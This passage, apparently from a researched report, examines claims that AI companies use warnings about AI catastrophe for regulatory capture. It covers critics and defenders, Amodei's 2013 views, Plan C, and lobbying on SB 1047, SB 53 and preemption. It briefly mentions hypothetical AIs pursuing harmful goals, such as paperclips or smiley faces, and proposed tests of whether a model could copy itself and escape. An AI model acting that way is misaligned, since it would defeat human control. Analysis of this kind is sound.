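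These descriptions are in tension. Tests good enough to support a company's promise ought to be good enough to support some kind of law. A company could reply that it can revise a promise within months as the science improves, while a statute may take years to amend. That is a fair argument for making the law flexible, but it does little to justify having no law.

Yew and Judge argue that outside evaluators do not remove the problem. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, often kept secret both its results and whether companies had acted on them. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for research by "independent" evaluators. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

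These critics do not argue that safety tools are ineffective or that companies are insincere about them. This caution makes their account plausible but hard to test, because it mainly describes a function that evaluations *can* serve. They show companies citing the immaturity of the science to argue against strict rules, but they do not show that this argument persuaded legislators. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that it could burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked the dangers of smaller models. The critics' account also fits 2023 and 2024 better than late 2026, when Amodei was asking for a binding law.

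### Who should design the rules

Five days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objected that a company calling for binding law can still hope to write it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, although he notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, partly because it would require competitors to do the testing that Anthropic already does.

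Karpf examines one proposal, that each leading company should give outside evaluators desks in its offices and employee-like access. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators who earned the same would probably depend on money from Anthropic's own backers.

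Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison supports his point about pay better than his point about government enforcement. American law already required Enron to have an outside audit, but Enron chose its auditor and also paid it for consulting. Congress responded by creating a public board to oversee auditors. Arnold and Toner had proposed a similar board for AI two years before Karpf wrote, so his objection to Amodei's version of outside evaluation does not necessarily rule out a better one.

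Other writers took the same position that week. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thought the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. But governments need technical knowledge, and Arnold and Toner found that even the agencies carrying out President Biden's order on AI were short of money and expert staff. An agency that cannot test a model itself has to rely on the company that made it, no matter who wrote the law.

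### Too much regulation or too little

The investors and the critics of Big Tech both speak of regulatory capture, but they predict opposite results. Andreessen and Sacks expect fear of catastrophe to produce strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow, while Kayser-Bril expects it to produce diluted or voluntary ones. Lobbying for compulsory licences would support only the investors' case, and lobbying to keep commitments voluntary would support only the critics'. People who cite both kinds of lobbying as proof of a single plot make the accusation impossible to refute.

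The investors' and critics' cases differ sharply on open-weight models. LeCun fears that safety rules will make open models illegal. Yew and Judge list open-source releases among the ways companies escape regulation, and they mention Meta, LeCun's former employer, as a possible beneficiary. An exemption for open models therefore protects competition in the investors' view and is a success for industry lobbying in the critics' view.

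The two sides also disagree about what a regulator would do. *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay critical of SB 1047, predicts that political pressure would gradually lead an agency set up to prevent catastrophes to regulate everyday uses of AI. The essay treats this as a danger, but someone worried about biased hiring software would welcome it, and it would mean that fear of catastrophe had led to action on present harms.

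Both cases could be right about the same law if its paperwork were expensive for a small company and its substantive rules changed nothing at a large one. This is roughly what Andreessen says happened with Dodd-Frank. But a critic making this argument needs separate evidence that the law raises costs for newcomers and that it has no effect on the leading companies.

Many investors oppose the critics of Big Tech as firmly as they oppose safety advocates. Arnold and Toner point to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy". They argue that by attacking each other, the two groups help reduce the opposition technology lobbyists face. If so, critics who accuse safety advocates of unknowingly serving the industry may be unknowingly serving it too.

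### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Arnold and Toner answer the distraction argument by arguing that the two groups often want the same policies. Independent audits, public records of AI incidents and clear liability rules would help with both biased software and dangerous future systems, even if the rules don't mention extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. Critics say that talk of extinction drives investment, but the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. Critics also say that such talk turns legislators' attention to the future, yet Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. The researchers are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a moratorium. Their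 evidence shows that work on present harms continued, but not how much more legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Experiments can make that comparison, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five short news items about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely those outcomes were, how serious they would be, or all three.

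The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, that rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so any true fall under those conditions was probably small.

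The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Participants could give every risk a high score, but a parliament has limited time to divide among bills. Participants also answered after reading five items, while the critics worry about years of headlines and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

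Extinction may hold the public's attention poorly, which would make it a weak choice of subject for companies trying to distract people. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children performed best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026 also found extinction the least effective theme for making people willing to act.

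Legislators could still respond differently from the public. The most direct evidence on this is *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in American states. Misinformation was a topic in 44 percent of the reports. None of them discussed the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison did. A count of topics is a rough measure, and state committees may differ from Congress or the European Commission, but in these committees concern about extinction had not displaced attention to present harms.

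AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* makes a further argument that does not depend on headlines. It accepts that work on present and long-term risks could in theory support each other, but argues that this breaks down when people multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the value of countless future generations, because the product outweighs any present harm. This conflict over priorities would remain even if every company were honest. It would also remain if future generations were left out, since a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion living people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The disagreement is then about whether the 1 percent is credible and whether such calculations should override people's rights.

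The group also traces how these priorities may reach legislators. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI safety, ran a fellowship that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later led the Senate's AI Insight Forums with three other senators. This shows access but not control over the result. According to Arnold and Toner, the forums produced a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, which was not what either group of campaigners had asked for.

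## How safety advocates reply, and what some of them concede

Safety advocates usually reply by defending the honesty of the people who give the warnings. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many of them read, published a detailed defence, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in October 2026. He is part of the movement he defends, and he helped the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo write a well-known forecast of how AI might develop. Alexander (2026) rejects the stories that company leaders warn of extinction for advertising, distraction or regulatory capture. He writes that many debates about AI are hard to resolve but this one isn't, because the stories are "clearly false".

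One safety advocate argues that experts who don't work for the big AI companies are just as worried as those who do, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He adds that a plot to use such warnings for regulatory capture would be "incredibly dumb".

### Experts outside the companies

Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half of whom put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or higher. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full time, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, began campaigning the same year. LeCun isn't worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs an AI company, which Alexander values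 at $3 billion.

The contrast with LeCun proves little. Strict rules could hurt his company and his plans for an open model, so his calm about AI risk also fits his interests. Bengio is a better example, because he had no product to advertise and nothing to gain from a licence that kept start-ups out. Alexander says that Hinton also had no affiliation with a major AI company, but that was true only after Hinton resigned from Google, where he had worked for ten years.

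Concern among people outside the AI companies is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but poor evidence about why a company repeats it. A firm that sells burglar alarms may exaggerate the crime rate even in a town where the police are worried about crime. Alexander also concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to warn about AI risk than people who have left or never joined. A few famous examples can't establish that, because the comparison has to include everyone in each group, even those who have said nothing.

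### What Amodei said before Anthropic

Alexander relies mainly on Dario Amodei to show that leaders were worried before they had companies. On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, spent hours discussing AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that studied how to make a superhuman AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, also took part. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript. OpenAI was founded two years after the conversation, and Anthropic seven years after it.

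So Amodei was interested in the subject long before he could profit from it. But Alexander's claim that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" in those days is wrong about Amodei, who is one of the sceptics in the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, then covers the world in smiley faces once it has the power. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because a system would need a detailed understanding of what pleases people to make them smile at all. He suggested that many potentially world-ending systems would fail because of their own mistakes about the world before they threatened anyone. He also thought that engineers could probably inspect the inner state of a system that only answered questions, and that they could always switch it off. He accepted that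 an AI could in principle pursue a worthless goal such as making paperclips. He said only that the field might or might not deserve to be taken seriously.

His alarm therefore grew after he went to work in the industry. He may have learned from watching the systems improve, but he may also have absorbed his colleagues' views or later found the fear useful. The 2013 transcript isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

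By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, then still a non-profit. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a set of notes from that July, records his view that the most valuable safety research also helped with present problems, and that people could do it in the same way as any other machine learning. This view was not alarmist, but in a podcast the same month he said he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get the organisations building AI to cooperate.

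Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of what followed inside OpenAI. Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

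This episode is better evidence than the 2013 meeting because the plan resembles the one that David Sacks called a cartel nine years later. Amodei had no company of his own to protect in 2017, and the colleague who was thinking about money disliked the idea. A sceptic could reply that a truce would have helped OpenAI because it was then well behind Google, but Brockman apparently saw no such advantage, though he had good reason to notice one.

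Even so, a person can start a business out of conviction and later come to depend on it. Some safety advocates describe how this could happen without anyone lying. Training the most capable models is so expensive that a company needs outside investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect a return. A company that gives up too much income for the sake of caution runs short of money and falls behind. The leading companies are then run by people whose sincere beliefs happened to let them keep going, and readers can't detect this selection from those leaders' early writings.

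### Whether such a plot would make business sense

One reply to the accusation is that such a plot would be dumb. A company that says its product could kill everyone gives legislators a reason to ban the product and plaintiffs a quotation to use in court. It might get a rule that stops its smaller rivals, but it has no guarantee that the rule won't restrict its own product too.

Other executives appear to have made this calculation. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about AI and extinction. If the fear helped the industry, they should have been spreading it, but most of them played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes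 most of the chips used to train AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google, however, said humanity might lose control of what it was developing. Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who plainly called AI an existential risk.

Lovely also retold a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought several researchers, including LeCun. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with their sudden push into AI. So at least one chief executive thought that talk of catastrophe would bring unwelcome attention from legislators.

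All this counts heavily against a conspiracy by the whole industry, but it is a much weaker defense of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three companies LeCun accused by name, because their leaders did give warnings. Their interests also differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose money if anyone slowed down, so Huang's reassurance is convenient for it. Alarm might be just as convenient for Anthropic, since a company with the best models might gain from a rule that kept competitors from catching up.

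Sam Altman's record is harder to interpret. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI had a hugely popular product, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In an essay published in September 2024, the only danger he mentioned was upheaval in the labour market. Lovely thinks Altman learned to soften his language because of investors and the fear of regulation, and that his 2015 statement was probably closer to what he believed. Lovely noticed a similar, smaller change in Amodei, who published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 about how well things could go.

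If warnings were good advertising, OpenAI should have issued more of them once it had something to sell. But a critic can explain the same timing differently. When OpenAI was a new non-profit, it needed donors and idealistic researchers, and fear of a badly built AI gave them a strong reason to join. Once it had customers and investors, it needed that fear less. Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has gained more than anyone from this kind of hype. In September 2026 Altman changed course again and backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, which no one would have predicted from either explanation.

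How much a company risks by warning about AI also depends on the rules that result. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) wrote that Amodei had described AI that could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, then proposed "relatively toothless" remedies. Legum saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. A company that expects mild rules risks little by describing an extreme danger, so the plot need not be as stupid as Alexander says. His argument is much stronger when a company asks for rules that could stop its own next model.

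### What people gave up by leaving

Advocates often point to people who risked money to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it. He refused, although by Alexander's figure this could have cost him $2 million in shares. After journalists reported on the clause, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned, so he did not lose them, but he had refused before he knew that. He then started a non-profit that warns about AI.

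Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 Sacks called "orchestrated", probably gave up more. Alexander infers that Coxon gave up millions of dollars in shares, but doesn't document the figure. Hinton, who was 75 and had a distinguished career behind him when he left Google, gave up less. He mostly gained the freedom to speak without worrying about the effect on his employer. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a non-profit research group.

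These departures count against Marc Andreessen's claim that safety professionals are "paid to be doomers". People who leave may gain fame and a salary from a donor, but someone who cared mainly about money would have stayed quiet and kept their shares. The departures do not show that the executives who stayed are equally sincere, and people like Coxon accuse those executives of recklessness.

Coxon's case also illustrates how a sincere person can help a company without meaning to. Legum thought Coxon's resignation had partly inspired Amodei's call for a slowdown. If critics are right that Amodei's plan favours Anthropic, then Coxon helped the company by quitting it in protest, without anyone having planned it.

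On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people still working at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A handful of executives might agree on a dishonest strategy, but they could hardly recruit more than a thousand engineers and researchers to it. But the signatories risked much less than Kokotajlo did, because they kept their jobs, signed alongside many others, and asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, which is much easier to support than a slowdown itself. Many AI company employees also own shares, so they may have the same financial interests as their employers.

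Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that AI company employees who fear extinction can have good reasons to stay, contrary to the view that they would quit if their fear were sincere. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that worried people and companies must stop building AI at once, whatever their competitors do. He prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But in case governments never agree to one, he wants to preserve Plan C, and employees who believe in that plan can stay for the sake of safety. Under Plan C, the companies that take safety seriously reach the brink of superintelligence first, stop for as long as their lead allows, use the time for safety research with very advanced AI, and release their system just before less careful rivals catch up.

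Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied two days later that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop, and needs a very good reason not to. He thinks quitting while raising the alarm clearly works. He and Alexander both support a global pause and believe the danger is real. Their disagreement suggests that resigning, when it means giving up a lot, is fairly good evidence that someone believes in the danger, but staying is only weak evidence that they don't.

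### Sincere people can still be useful

Most of these replies defend the advocates' sincerity, which the "useful idiot" charge already assumes. In Bruce Yandle's terms, they show that the advocates are Baptists, people who support a regulation for moral reasons. A company that wanted a favourable law would be glad to have Bengio and Kokotajlo argue for it, precisely because nobody could accuse them of promoting a product. Alexander's essay argues against a plot, so it does not answer Garry Tan's version of the accusation, which is only that worried people could be "unintentionally aiding" big companies.

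Some critics set aside the question of motive. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. To answer him, an advocate has to discuss those decisions, because old transcripts can't settle whether a particular rule concentrates the industry or, if it does, whether the added safety is worth it.

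Alexander's own strategy gives these critics some support. Plan C works better the further ahead the safety-minded companies are, because their lead is all the time they will have for research. Someone who fears extinction and doesn't care about anyone's profits therefore has a reason to want those companies to stay ahead, and so do their shareholders. Alexander says this openly and understands who benefits, so he isn't being duped, but his aims and Anthropic's commercial interests do align in this scenario.

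Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he says he has only medium confidence in his view. He compares Plan C to a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds "openly domineering and jingoistic". Alexander's plan has a far gentler tone, but Buterin thinks the two are basically the same in practice, because both rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, that *we* are the good people, and that we should therefore build it before the bad people do.

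Plan C differs in that the leader is supposed to stop and spend its lead on safety. Outsiders cannot check that promise in advance. The company would have to keep it when breaking it was most profitable, and after years of its supporters arguing for keeping it ahead. Anyone who relies on Plan C has to trust the companies' future conduct, and evidence that their founders were sincere in 2017 gives only modest support for that trust.

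### How the movement helped to create the companies

Ben Landau-Taylor, an industrial analyst who knew the movement's leaders in its early days, argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that advocates have already helped the people they oppose. He says they inspired ambitious people to build superhuman AI by telling them it was achievable and immensely powerful. He doubts that superintelligence is near, but his criticism is mostly about strategy, and someone who expects superintelligence next year could accept much of it.

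Landau-Taylor's history starts with DeepMind. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended a conference on AI safety, signed an open letter there, and within months helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and Karnofsky, who by then led the foundation's work, received a seat on OpenAI's board. From 2015 the movement also invited the heads of AI laboratories to recruit at its conferences, and Landau-Taylor thinks it supplied a substantial share of the laboratories' best researchers.

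He says he saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up the research. Both knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible, but by his account neither could say why the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh that risk.

Landau-Taylor claims that the advocates "caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", which is more than his evidence supports. Neural networks began to beat older methods by a wide margin in 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were soon competing for the people who understood them. Somebody would probably have built large language models without Yudkowsky. But advocates quite likely hastened the work, and they certainly helped decide who would lead it. Landau-Taylor adds that several of them have since said they regret their part in launching the companies.

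He expects the same mistake in Washington. He thinks that if advocates persuade the American government that AI is the key to the future, it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies, rather than regulate it to a halt. The advocates would then be useful idiots for the army instead of a company. He also argues that delay is pointless because American institutions are getting worse, so a few extra years would leave a less competent government in charge. Many advocates reply that they want the time for technical research on controlling AI, which accumulates whether or not governments improve. That is a fair answer to his point about delay, but it doesn't address what a frightened government would do.

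### Money, family and friendship

Anthropic's ties to the movement are closer still. The siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Landau-Taylor notes that Daniela is married to Karnofsky and that Dario had been his roommate. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took the seat and in 2023 joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Anthropic also received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism, the charitable movement that provided much of the money for AI safety. After FTX collapsed in fraud, its administrators sold its shares in Anthropic.

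The connections extend to policy research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, $10.5 million for work on AI governance. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend it. Matheny was briefly a trustee of the body Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission, and stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

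The transcript that Alexander cites as proof of Amodei's sincerity also records the beginning of these ties. Karnofsky opened the 2013 meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt had often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. He later led the largest funder of AI safety work and then joined Anthropic. Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, later directed AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy.

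Landau-Taylor overstates the case when he writes that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's household "controls" Anthropic, since she shares power with her brother, the board and some very large investors. Close ties also haven't always made people obedient. Toner got her seat on OpenAI's board through these same connections, and she used it to try to remove the company's chief executive. The more serious worry is that a foundation could go easy on Anthropic without being told to, because the people who decide on its grants would have to criticize their friends.

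Some advocates say that this has happened. On the movement's discussion forums, they have complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to pay for anything that might stop the companies, that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had money in Anthropic, and that friendships there were a bigger problem than the money. One said the movement had invested heavily in model evaluations and voluntary company commitments because it was biased towards trusting the laboratories. Yew and Judge say something similar about safety research, but these advocates think that AI may well kill everyone. Their evidence is mostly personal experience, and the foundation had disappointed several of them.

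Others point to the accusers' finances. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, and that they have selfish reasons for wanting AI unregulated. Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns against what it considers misconduct by AI companies. He grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His reply is useful to anyone who assumed that only one side had money behind it, but the accusation could be true even if people are paid to spread it.

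### Advocates who wanted a separation

Alexander had once been uneasy about how close safety advocates were to AI developers. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, whose title refers to an imagined world where environmentalists and oil companies belong to one friendly profession, he pointed out that two of the biggest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest developers. He saw the case for this, since the people who build aeroplanes also try to stop them crashing. But many in the movement thought the best hope was to delay superintelligence, and helping to advance AI seemed to do the opposite.

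Some readers of Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on a forum for effective altruists, were blunter. One wrote that the safety community "has created the AGI race" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work). Another thought effective altruists might have to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

Landau-Taylor dates the public break to 2022, when leading advocates began to speak against the laboratories. The break was never complete. The Amodeis had left OpenAI citing ideas about AI safety, but they then founded another frontier AI company. Kokotajlo and Coxon instead left their employers to warn the public.

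Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, conceded in the discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of rules to prevent extinction had not thought very much about how regulatory capture might make extinction *more* likely. He also distrusted the argument that regulation is terrible but worth trying because the alternative is worse. Another participant replied that nearly all the policy specialists they regularly spoke to had thought about it, at least far enough to name the easy cases, such as a government that proves worse than the companies at making AI safe. A harder case is a regulator that comes to depend on the leading developers and certifies whatever they were going to build anyway, which would mean safety advocates had helped create an official assurance that the systems they fear are safe.

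## What AI companies have lobbied for

Until 2026, most large AI companies opposed binding rules on AI. They should have been asking legislators for such rules if they were using fear of catastrophe to shut out their rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's main bill on catastrophic AI risk, as did the investors who complain most about regulatory capture. Anthropic accepted more regulation than the other companies, though usually less than safety advocates wanted. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both called for limits on their own industry, but Altman has been much vaguer about who would enforce them.

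### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

The best evidence for the accusation is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Licensing is a form of what Stigler called control over entry, and the head of the leading company was asking for it. Altman told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have needed a licence.

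Congress never created the agency, and OpenAI appears to have made little effort to get one. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If he had wanted licences to keep out competitors, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how cheaply a rival could build a good open model.

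OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules in Brussels since before the testimony. EU governments were considering whether the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would have subjected them to requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a paper, later obtained by TIME magazine, arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" even though people could put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left such systems out of the high-risk category and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so this outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

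That autumn the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace even the shorter list with self-regulation, partly to protect Mistral, a French start-up that published open-weight models. So a small open-model developer and some of the world's largest companies were pushing for weaker rules. The final Act still kept binding duties for general-purpose models. When the European Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies meet them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused.

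### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a better test because it would have bound the leading developers and had a real chance of becoming law. In its final form it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

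OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that rules on the risks the bill addressed should come from the federal government and that it could drive talent out of California. Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, since the original developer might be held responsible for what others did with them. a16z and Y Combinator campaigned against it on behalf of start-ups, which put them on the same side as the companies they had said would gain from safety rules. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, was the main exception among the heads of large developers, but he did not support the bill until late August.

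A company might oppose a state bill because it hopes to shape a national one. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules, but the three federal bills it had endorsed a few weeks earlier would not have imposed binding safety duties on it. They dealt with a testing institute, computing resources for researchers and AI education.

Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended the bill. It objected to creating a new state agency for frontier models and to letting the state punish a developer before any harm occurred. It preferred a law that held companies responsible when a careless safety plan led to a catastrophe. The legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic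 was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic's letters fit poorly with the investors' theory, because a company that hoped to capture a regulator would want one to be created. They fit better with the theory held by critics of Big Tech, since Anthropic used its reputation for caution to get a weaker bill. Amodei's argument that the science was too young for prescriptive rules could also explain the letters, but they can't show on their own whether he believed it or just disliked regulation.

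### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a means of shutting models down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and OpenAI also asked Newsom to count a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or agreed to federal testing. Both companies spoke more favorably of the law after it passed.

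New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies, an outcome that critics accuse Anthropic of wanting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the amended law.

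In these cases the companies were more supportive of laws that required less of them. The leading developers already published safety frameworks by 2025, so a requirement to publish one changed little for them. In California, however, Anthropic supported SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, when its support could still help the bill pass, while OpenAI and Meta praised the law too late to affect its passage.

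### Overriding the states

AI companies have asked the federal government to override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relieve AI companies of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban, and a16z wanted it too.

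Amodei opposed the ban on state AI laws in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Republican and Democratic states continued to legislate.

The ten-year ban would have removed state rules without replacing them, sparing start-ups as well as large companies the cost of compliance. The campaign for it is therefore evidence that Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted less regulation, and evidence against the claim that they wanted a barrier to new competitors.

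Anthropic does not oppose preemption in principle. In June 2026 it told Congress not to block state rules unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, adds that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

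### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both camps also spent money on the November 2026 congressional and state elections, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, which focused on state elections.

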